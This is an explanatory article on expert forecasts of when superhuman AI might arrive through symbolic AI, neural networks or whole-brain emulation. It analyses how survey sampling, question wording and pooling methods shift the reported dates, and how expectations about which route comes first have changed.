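# Estimated timelines to superhuman AI by symbolic AI, neural networks and whole-brain emulation

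## Three routes to superhuman AI and how a timeline estimate is stated

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about when, or whether, anybody will. The literature discusses three main routes. In symbolic AI, people write knowledge into the machine as explicit rules. Neural networks learn their abilities from data. Whole-brain emulation (WBE) would copy a human brain into software. The routes depend on different inputs, so forecasters need different evidence for each, and a date estimated for one is a poor estimate for the others.

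### What counts as superhuman

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it. The definition requires both a large margin over humans and breadth across nearly all domains. Some existing programs have the margin without the breadth. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but it does nothing else. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), therefore rates systems on two separate scales. Performance is how a system compares with skilled adults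 at a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A superintelligence has to score at the top of both scales.

Human-level AI matches people across a broad range of tasks but does not greatly exceed them. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" if it matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is worded differently from survey to survey. Present systems already outperform people at many things, so Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the first human-level general system to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. When it counts as a superintelligence would then depend on its weakest domains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds no principled argument that progress must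 stop at the level of the best humans, but this does not settle how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents about that separately. A date for human-level AI is only the earliest possible date for superintelligence, so it should not be used as an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

Definitions of superhuman AI also differ in how capable the machine must be. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology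 can still give different years if one means a machine that outperforms the best individual and the other means one that outperforms a whole research field.

### The three routes

Symbolic AI, also called good old-fashioned AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. A program uses these to draw conclusions by logical inference or to search for a good action. An early example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which followed typed English instructions about a small world of toy blocks. It could do this because a person had worked out in advance the knowledge it needed. The founders of AI research conjectured in 1955 that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and symbolic AI relies on such descriptions. It needs human knowledge work most, because somebody has to find the descriptions and write them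 down. Faster computers allow a deeper search, but they do not supply missing rules.

A neural network consists of simple connected units whose connection strengths start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce it. The large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT learn grammar, facts and programming this way, without anyone writing rules for them, and the developers may not know how the finished network works. Training mainly requires computing power and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. They are less certain about the supply of high-quality data, which may run short, though training on experience that the systems generate themselves may make up for it.

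Whole-brain emulation would start from a particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the work into scanning the brain in fine detail, interpreting the scan as a network of cells and connections with known properties, and running the resulting model on a computer with a simulated body. The model's competence would come from the copied brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not have to understand why the cortex is organised as it is. Scanning and neuroscience are therefore the critical inputs, along with a large computer to run the model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add the recording of live brain activity, which reveals how the connected cells behave, and describe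 today's models as severely short of data.

An emulation in this sense reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, while a simulation matches only the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary model belongs to the neural-network route, however human it sounds.

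These differences reflect a trade-off between understanding and computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom rank models of the brain on a scale that begins with "classic AI", passes through networks of simplified units and ends at quantum interactions in and between molecules. Further along the scale, the modeller needs less understanding but more computing power. The routes to superhuman AI differ in roughly the same way. This affects timeline estimates because forecasters can extend the long records of growth in computing power, but have no comparable curve for human insight.

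### Hybrid and brain-inspired systems

Many real systems fall between the routes. A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system joins trained networks with explicit symbols, rules, search or proof checking. In AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's leading players, networks suggested promising moves and a search procedure examined where they led. Genewein and colleagues mention a more recent example, in which an AI system generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Many were formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of the network's argument by fixed logical rules and catch errors.

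Hybrids are hard to assign to one route in a timeline. They depend on training, and therefore on computing power and data, which is a reason to count them with neural networks. But an advocate of symbolic AI can argue that the search or the checker is the indispensable part. A forecaster has to decide how to count hybrids before giving dates by route, because otherwise the same machine could be counted as confirming two rival predictions.

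Brain-inspired (or neuromorphic) AI lies between neural networks and emulation. It borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Morris and colleagues call present network designs only loosely brain-inspired and note that the transformer, the design behind current language models, succeeds without human-like learning. Designs could follow the brain much more closely as neuroscience advances. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. If he is right, better brain scanning could bring superhuman AI sooner, even if it never leads to a finished emulation.

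### From a copied human to a superhuman machine

A faithful copy of a human brain would think only as well as the person it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom count emulation as successful at the species level if it produces the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, and early versions may fall short of that. An estimated arrival date for emulation is therefore a date for human-level AI rather than superintelligence, which requires something more.

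The simplest way to enhance an emulation is to speed it up. On sufficiently powerful hardware it could run at ten times the human rate and do a decade of thinking in a year, although it would still be the same mind. Software can also be copied together with everything it has learned, so one trained emulation could become a workforce. Ten thousand copies at ten times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of work in one year, as much as 10,000 people do in ten years. That is close to the amount of labour in the research field that Genewein and colleagues use as their yardstick, but the work might not match the field's in quality, because copies of one person share that person's blind spots.

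Researchers could also improve the quality of an emulation's thinking by enlarging parts of it or retuning how it learns, and they could test each change on a spare copy. But improving a mind on purpose requires much of the functional understanding that copying a brain lets builders skip, so emulation would lose its main attraction at this stage.

How soon emulations can be run fast or in large numbers depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios for the arrival of emulation. When computing power came last, running the first emulation cost between a million and a billion dollars, so few copies would be affordable. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computing power was already cheap, and a project could often run a great many emulations, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

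### How to read an estimate

A complete estimate is a probability distribution that gives the chance of superhuman AI arriving in each year. Adding the probabilities up to a given year gives the chance that it will have arrived by then. Forecasters usually report the years by which this total reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% year is the median, which is not a deadline and may not be the most likely single year. The gap between the 10% and 90% years indicates how uncertain the forecaster is, and a median reported alone omits this uncertainty.

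In surveys, "median" also means the middle answer among respondents. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because some respondents gave years centuries ahead and none could offset them with a year in the past. Most surveys report medians for this reason.

A forecaster may assign some probability to the AI never being built. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 16.5% did so when asked for their 90% year. The averages excluded these answers, so the published 90% date reflects only the respondents who gave a year.

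Most estimates also carry a condition. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which removes the chance of a war or collapse that halts research. Other forecasts hold only if the event happens at all. To drop such a condition, one multiplies:

P(arrival by year T) = P(it ever arrives) × P(arrival by year T, if it ever arrives)

Sandberg's model of the requirements for emulation gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2064 "if it ever arrives". In 20% of his scenarios it never does, so the overall chance of arrival by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation applies to his other dates.

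| Year | Chance of arrival by then, if emulation ever arrives | Chance with a 20% "never" included |
|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 25% | 20% |
| 2064 | 50% | 40% |
| 2080 | 75% | 60% |

The median also changes. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens in about 2072 if we interpolate linearly between the last two rows. There is no longer a 90% year, because the overall chance can never exceed 80%.

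Sandberg warns against taking the 20% as a serious bound. It covers only scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough, and his model assumes that researchers can turn a scan into a working model. The figure is also sensitive to the input data. With an older data set on the cost of computing, the conditional median moved earlier, to 2059, but the share of scenarios without emulation rose to 51%. Emulation then has about a 25% chance of arriving by 2059 and no overall median year, because it occurs in fewer than half of the scenarios. Comparing only the conditional medians would make the second version seem more optimistic.

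A timeline estimate also needs to specify the event it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

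Forecasters estimate timelines in three ways. They can survey people, usually AI researchers or experienced forecasters, whose answers draw on much knowledge but vary with the wording of the question. They can extrapolate a trend, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems complete on their own, to see when it crosses a chosen threshold. This works only if the trend continues and the threshold is the right one. They can also model the requirements for superhuman AI. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and makes a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

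## Reading the dates in expert surveys

Since 1972, polls of researchers have produced 50% dates for human-level AI that run from 2022 to 2164. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the questions. Anyone who wants to use a survey date should first find out six things:

1. Whom did the organisers ask? People who attend conferences on general AI have expected it sooner than the most cited authors in the field.
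2. How many people answered, and what share of those invited?
3. What exactly is the event? A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is easier to build than one that does every task better and more cheaply than people.
4. On what condition does the date hold? Several surveys told respondents to rule out catastrophes and other interruptions of science.
5. What form did the question take? Respondents may name a year for a given probability, give a probability for a given year, or choose among date bands.
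6. How did the organisers pool the answers? A median year, an average of probability curves and a count of votes can yield different dates from the same opinions.

The table describes the main surveys in these terms. Müller and Bostrom collected the details of the first three. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

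| Survey | Who answered | Event and condition | Question and pooling | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | Computing with intelligence at adult human level | Number of years; count of answers | 2022, on the reading below |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes at a Dartmouth College conference | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | Date bands; count of votes | After 2056 (41% chose "never") |
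| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 participants of a conference on general AI; response rate unknown | Machine passes the Turing test; passes a third-grade exam; does Nobel-level research | Year for each probability; median | 2040; 2030; 2045 |
| FHI, 2011 | 35 conference participants (about 41%) | Machine can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, if no global catastrophe halts progress | Year for each probability; median | 2050 |
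| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people (31%) in four groups | HLMI: does most human professions at least as well as a typical human, if science continues without major disruption | Year for each probability; median | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | Authors from two publication venues (738 in 2022) | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, on the same condition | Years or probabilities; average of fitted curves | 2061 and 2060 |
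| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 answers to 19,874 invitations (10%); 1,580 analysed | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | 2042 |

Müller and Bostrom print the results of Michie's survey as percentages, but they are probably head counts. The figures are 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They add up to 62, which fits 62 of the 67 people answering and five leaving the question blank, whereas percentages would leave 38% of respondents unexplained. Also, no number of respondents out of 67 rounds to 17%, since eleven are 16.4% and twelve are 17.9%. Only Michie's original graph could confirm that they are head counts. Read as percentages, the figures show no majority for any date, but as head counts they show that 37 of 62 respondents (60%) expected adult-level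 machine intelligence within fifty years, and the median answer is fifty years, or 2022.

### Whose opinion the date reflects

Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 depends heavily on one of their four groups. Participants of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both the members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI authors. The AGI enthusiasts also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. A different mix of the same people could have moved the overall median by up to ten years.

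AI Impacts tries to avoid this by writing to every author it can reach from six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in it. They also looked up non-respondents to see who was missing. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

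Sarma and colleagues point to a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the latest round think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The leaders of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does. If their staff agree with them, 2042 is too late as a summary of the whole field. The respondents also answered 21 months before the figure appeared, and before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 were released.

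### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks about the same achievement in two ways, and the 2023 answers were 69 years apart. One random subset of respondents estimated when machines would reach HLMI, meaning they can do every *task* unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another subset estimated when machines would reach "full automation of labor", meaning they can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts told both groups to consider only whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

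The order of the two dates is as puzzling as the gap between them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, but respondents put it decades after HLMI. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the December 2024 round it was still 56 years, with HLMI forecast for 2042 and the automation of all occupations for 2098.

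Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they list several possible causes. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption likely enough to delay the median by about seventy years. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite the instruction not to.

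Both dates are defensible. The occupation question made people consider concrete cases, which may have corrected a careless first guess, while the task question is shorter and leaves less room for misreading. The answers don't show which date is better, so a forecaster who uses these surveys should use both. Quoting only 2047 leaves out an uncertainty larger than the whole change in the HLMI date since 2016.

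A smaller change in the question also affects the date. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was about 2040 with the first form, 17 years after the survey, and about 2057 with the second, 34 years after. The published date of 2047 comes from a blend of the two sets of answers, weighted equally.

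The share of AI@50 voters who answered "never" also depended on the question. Asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of those who voted chose "never". Only 14% chose it when the question was how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought.

### How organisers turn answers into one date

Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that respondents gave, so very late answers had no extra influence.

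AI Impacts uses the whole of each person's opinion. Every respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to them (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution), which gives that person's chance of HLMI by any year T. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

P(HLMI by T) = [P₁(by T) + P₂(by T) + … + Pₙ(by T)] ÷ n

The published date is the year in which the respondents' average probability of arrival reaches 50%. Suppose that three researchers name 2030, 2040 and 2150 as their 50% years and give chances of 70%, 50% and 2% for arrival by 2040. The median year is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 41%, so the published date would be some years later. This averaging may explain part of the difference between Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 and the later dates from AI Impacts.

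The headline date of 2047 also depends on an assumption built into the fitted curves. A gamma distribution always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of a researcher who thinks that HLMI may never come. This makes 2047 closer to a conditional date than to an overall one, as the previous section uses those terms.

Plots of these results usually show a band around the average curve, and the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this is because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, not because respondents agreed more closely. Tom Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 data in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and published the code, which readers can use to pool the answers in other ways.

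### From human-level AI to superintelligence

All of these dates are for human-level AI. To gauge how soon superhuman AI might follow, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

To get a typical lag from these two numbers, one needs a rule for the years in between. The simplest is a constant chance k per year, so that the probability of superintelligence within t years of HLMI is 1 − e^(−kt). Setting this to 75% at 30 years gives k = 0.046, or about 4.5% a year. The same k implies 9% within two years, close to the 10% that respondents gave, so the rule fits both answers well. The median lag is then ln 2 ÷ k, or 15 years. The same calculation for each group gives the following:

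| Group | 50% year for HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Implied median lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-AI conferences | 2040 | 90% | 9 years | 2049 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 60% | 23 years | 2071 |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 55% | 26 years | 2076 |
| Most cited authors | 2050 | 50% | 30 years | 2080 |
| All respondents | 2040 | 75% | 15 years | 2055 |

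The general-AI participants and the most cited authors differed by 10 years on HLMI but by 31 years on superintelligence. People who expected HLMI early also expected superintelligence to follow quickly. There is therefore more disagreement behind a single survey date for superintelligence than behind one for HLMI.

Adding two medians is also only a rough method, because HLMI might come much later than its median year but cannot come much earlier, and the lag is skewed in the same way. A better estimate adds the lag to each possible year for HLMI, weighted by that year's probability. Müller and Bostrom's 10%, 50% and 90% years for HLMI are 2022, 2040 and 2075. With straight lines between these points and the constant yearly chance above, the probability of superintelligence reaches 50% in about 2063, eight years later than the simple sum. This calculation assumes that the lag does not depend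 on when HLMI arrives, which is doubtful given the differences between the groups.

AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016, about AI that is "vastly better than humans". The median answers in 2023 were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. The 30-year figure implies a median lag of about 23 years, which gives a date of about 2070 if HLMI arrives in 2047. This lag is longer than Müller and Bostrom's, which is odd because HLMI in the AI Impacts sense already beats human workers at every task, so it should need less improvement than a machine that equals a typical worker in most professions. The AI Impacts target is somewhat more demanding, which may explain some of the difference, but respondents may also not have paid close attention to the definitions.

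### Panels and recent polls

A panel repeatedly questions the same people, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its eighth wave, which opened in April 2026, again covered the arrival of AGI, defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

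These years are conditional. Multiplying out as in the previous section gives the experts' overall probability by 2050 as roughly 40%, so their overall median is later than 2050. The panel is therefore more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents of December 2024, who put HLMI at 2042, even though its members had seen another sixteen months of progress and its definition leaves out physical work, which would suggest an earlier date. Who answers and how the question is put evidently have a large effect here as well.

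In the AGI question, panelists also forecast what other panelists will agree on, which is different from forecasting the event. The Forecasting Research Institute once blurred this distinction when its report gave 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would say the state of AI most resembled that scenario. The answer would also be 23% if every expert were certain that a 23% minority would choose the scenario, but the probability that it was the most popular choice would then be close to zero.

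A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some of the apparent movement towards earlier dates may come from easier definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median in the three-to-five-year band, or about 2029 to 2031. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. A poll of about a hundred volunteers is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

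### How well such dates have held up

Except for Michie's, the 50% dates in the table are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. The 10% dates have passed for all three AGI-09 milestones (2020) and for Müller and Bostrom's HLMI (2022). Even if none of these events happened on time, that would be only weak evidence against the forecasts, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Eighteen of Michie's 62 respondents expected adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, by 1992, and they were wrong. Those who said fifty years were probably too early as well, since respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey still put HLMI 24 years away.

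A more general criticism is that AI always seems to be about a generation away. Müller and Bostrom, citing a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. A predicted date that moved a year later every year would provide no information about the technology. The surveys do not follow this pattern closely. The median was 50 years ahead in 1972, 39 in 2011, about 27 in 2012–13, 45 in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Between 2016 and 2024 the AI Impacts date moved 19 years earlier.

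So researchers do respond to events, though perhaps too strongly. They cut 13 of those 19 years from their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a fourteen-month period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same months, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but respondents still seem to have revised their general outlook more than their forecasts for specific tasks.

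Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check, and one of them already looks much too late. The pooled answers in 2023 implied a 50% chance that machines would prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045. Since then, an AI system has produced the mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention. If some of these meet the standard of the leading journals, machines reached this milestone nearly two decades before the median date. Experts also disagree widely about future progress in mathematics. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

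Readers can also check LEAP's forecasts of time horizons against each other. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When the survey wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on the benchmark run by METR, an evaluation organisation. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, yet the median expert gave 2030 for eight hours and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, and some experts may have expected progress to slow. If they did not, 2030 is later than their own near-term forecast implies. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model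 to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey period, so anyone who had already replied had used the older figures.

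## Which route experts expected to arrive first

When a survey gives a date for human-level AI, that date covers every way of building it. Few surveys have included a question about how the first such machine would work, and the wording has varied greatly between them. In the polls of 2009 to 2013, respondents had no clear favourite and many took emulation seriously. More recent forecasters give neural networks most of the probability, although most AI researchers in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up present methods would be enough.

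### Polls before the success of deep learning

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey that asked 21 participants at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on general AI, which software paradigm the first human-level systems would be based on. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eight options. Seven were single techniques, including neural networks, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, evolutionary learning and a large hand-written store of knowledge, and the eighth was an integrative design that combines several techniques. A strong majority thought that integrative designs were more likely to make a critical contribution than any single technique. Probability theory did best among the single techniques, but none had strong support from more than a few respondents.

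The respondents' comments on research funding suggest one reason for the integrative design's popularity. Several pointed out that well-funded projects built on a single paradigm had failed before, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. They preferred modest grants to many groups with different approaches. The form of the question probably helped too. Somebody who believed in neural networks but thought they would need some logic could choose the integrative design without giving up on networks, whereas every other option meant choosing one technique over the rest. Respondents also answered under their own names at a conference attended by advocates of rival techniques, which may have encouraged diplomatic answers. The result is therefore good evidence that these 21 people distrusted single techniques, but it reveals little about which technique they expected to contribute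 most.

The FHI poll of 2011 came closer to asking about the route. Sandberg and Bostrom asked: "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Respondents had to circle the most likely of three options, and 32 of the 35 did so:

| Option | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole-brain emulation) | 8 | 25% |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 | 37.5% |
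| Completely artificial | 12 | 37.5% |

Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this result from an even split. If all three options were equally popular, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 61% of the time (chi-squared = 1.0, with 10.7 answers expected for each option). The 32 people were also not a random sample, as they had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence. Even if they had been, the share of the larger group choosing emulation could be anywhere from about 13% to 42%. Emulation was clearly a familiar idea at the conference. When the same poll asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating or uploading a brain, usually that of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey.

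The three options also do not match the three routes. A symbolic system is "completely artificial", but a neural network could fall under either of the last two options, depending on how much its loose resemblance to the brain counts. If the first human-level system were a large language model, the 24 people who circled those two options could all claim to have been right.

### Why the shares in the largest poll are not probabilities

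Müller and Bostrom asked their 170 respondents a broader question in 2012–13, namely which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI". Respondents could tick as many of 17 boxes as they liked. The question had two purposes. It was meant to make people think about what HLMI would require before they gave a date, and to show whether supporters of different approaches expected different dates. Müller and Bostrom called their list eclectic and attached little importance to the particular options. Sorted by route, which they did not do themselves, the answers look like this:

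| Route or role | Box and share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | Artificial neural networks 39.6% |
| Symbolic AI | Logic-based systems 21.3% |
| Emulation | Whole-brain emulation 29.0% |
| Brain-inspired AI | Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience 42.0% |
| Hybrids | Integrated cognitive architectures 42.0% |
| Inputs useful to several routes | Cognitive science 47.9%; faster hardware 37.3%; large datasets 35.5% |
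| Other techniques | Embodied systems 34.9%; evolutionary algorithms 29.0%; algorithmic complexity theory 20.7%; swarm intelligence 13.6%; robotics 4.1%; Bayesian nets 2.6% |
| Unlisted methods | Completely unknown 32.5%; known to at least one researcher 23.7% |
| None | No method will ever contribute 17.8% |

The table shows the share of respondents who ticked each approach. The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, and the figures of 40% for neural networks, 29% for emulation and 21% for symbolic AI can't be read as probabilities. Dividing everything by 4.74, which would give emulation 6%, would not fix this, because a tick would still count the same whether the respondent was nearly certain of an approach or thought it barely worth mentioning.

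The question was also about which approaches would contribute to HLMI, not which would succeed first. A researcher who was sure that the first HLMI would be a neural network could still select emulation, because brain scans might suggest better network designs, and cognitive science, because it might suggest what to train the network on. Cognitive science ranked first, but it is a field of study, and nobody can build a machine from it alone.

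Some ticks did not reflect firm opinions. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 must have named a year or skipped the question.

Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. For example, people who favoured logic-based systems did not expect HLMI noticeably later than people who favoured neural networks. The survey therefore does not support giving each approach its own date, but it is a weak test. Respondents ticked nearly five approaches each, so the supporters of any two were largely the same people, and the dates varied so widely that a difference of a few years between groups would have been hard to detect.

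### Who believed in emulation

The four groups in this survey gave similar answers about approaches, except on whole-brain emulation. Among participants of the AGI conferences, 46% selected it, while none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI authors did.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If 29% of the most cited authors had favoured emulation, as in the survey overall, the probability of finding no supporters among 29 replies would be about 1 in 20,000. The overall share depends heavily on who took part. The AGI participants supplied about 33 of the 49 ticks for emulation, and without them the share falls to roughly 16%. But 29 replies are too few to show that none of the most cited authors favoured emulation, since up to a tenth of them could have done so without any appearing in the sample.

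The AGI conference attendees were probably more familiar with whole-brain emulation than the most cited authors were. Müller and Bostrom hosted the conferences in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom had published their study of emulation four years earlier. The most cited authors were senior researchers, most of them in technical AI, which does not involve scanning brains. The attendees may have been too hopeful about emulation as a result, and the most cited authors may have been too dismissive.

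Neither group had much expertise in the fields that emulation most depends on. Only three of the 170 respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline, compared with 107 from computer science. The 46% and the 0% are therefore mostly computer scientists' opinions about another field. AI researchers were already divided about the brain in 2006, when 44 of 89 voters at the AI@50 conference thought that within fifty years people would understand its basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 19 thought they never would. Emulation is supposed to require less understanding than that, so the vote is only indirect evidence of what they expected from it.

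### How opinion changed after deep learning

Respondents answered Müller and Bostrom's survey just as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was starting to produce striking results. Three of the options they could tick were neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, a combination that resembles how large language models are now built. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each one. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised raw data online, so a reader could count how many people ticked all three.

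Later forecasts are much more one-sided. Matthew_Barnett asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By November 2024, 267 people had answered, with a median probability of 95% and a mean of 85%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016) gave emulation a 1.3% chance. In 2011, a quarter of the FHI respondents had thought emulation the most likely form of the first human-level machine.

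These figures measure the change only roughly, because different people answered different questions. Metaculus users are volunteers interested in forecasting, and many are not AI researchers. Still, the drop in support for emulation is too large for differences in wording alone to explain. Neural networks had meanwhile produced systems that people could use, but nobody had emulated a human brain.

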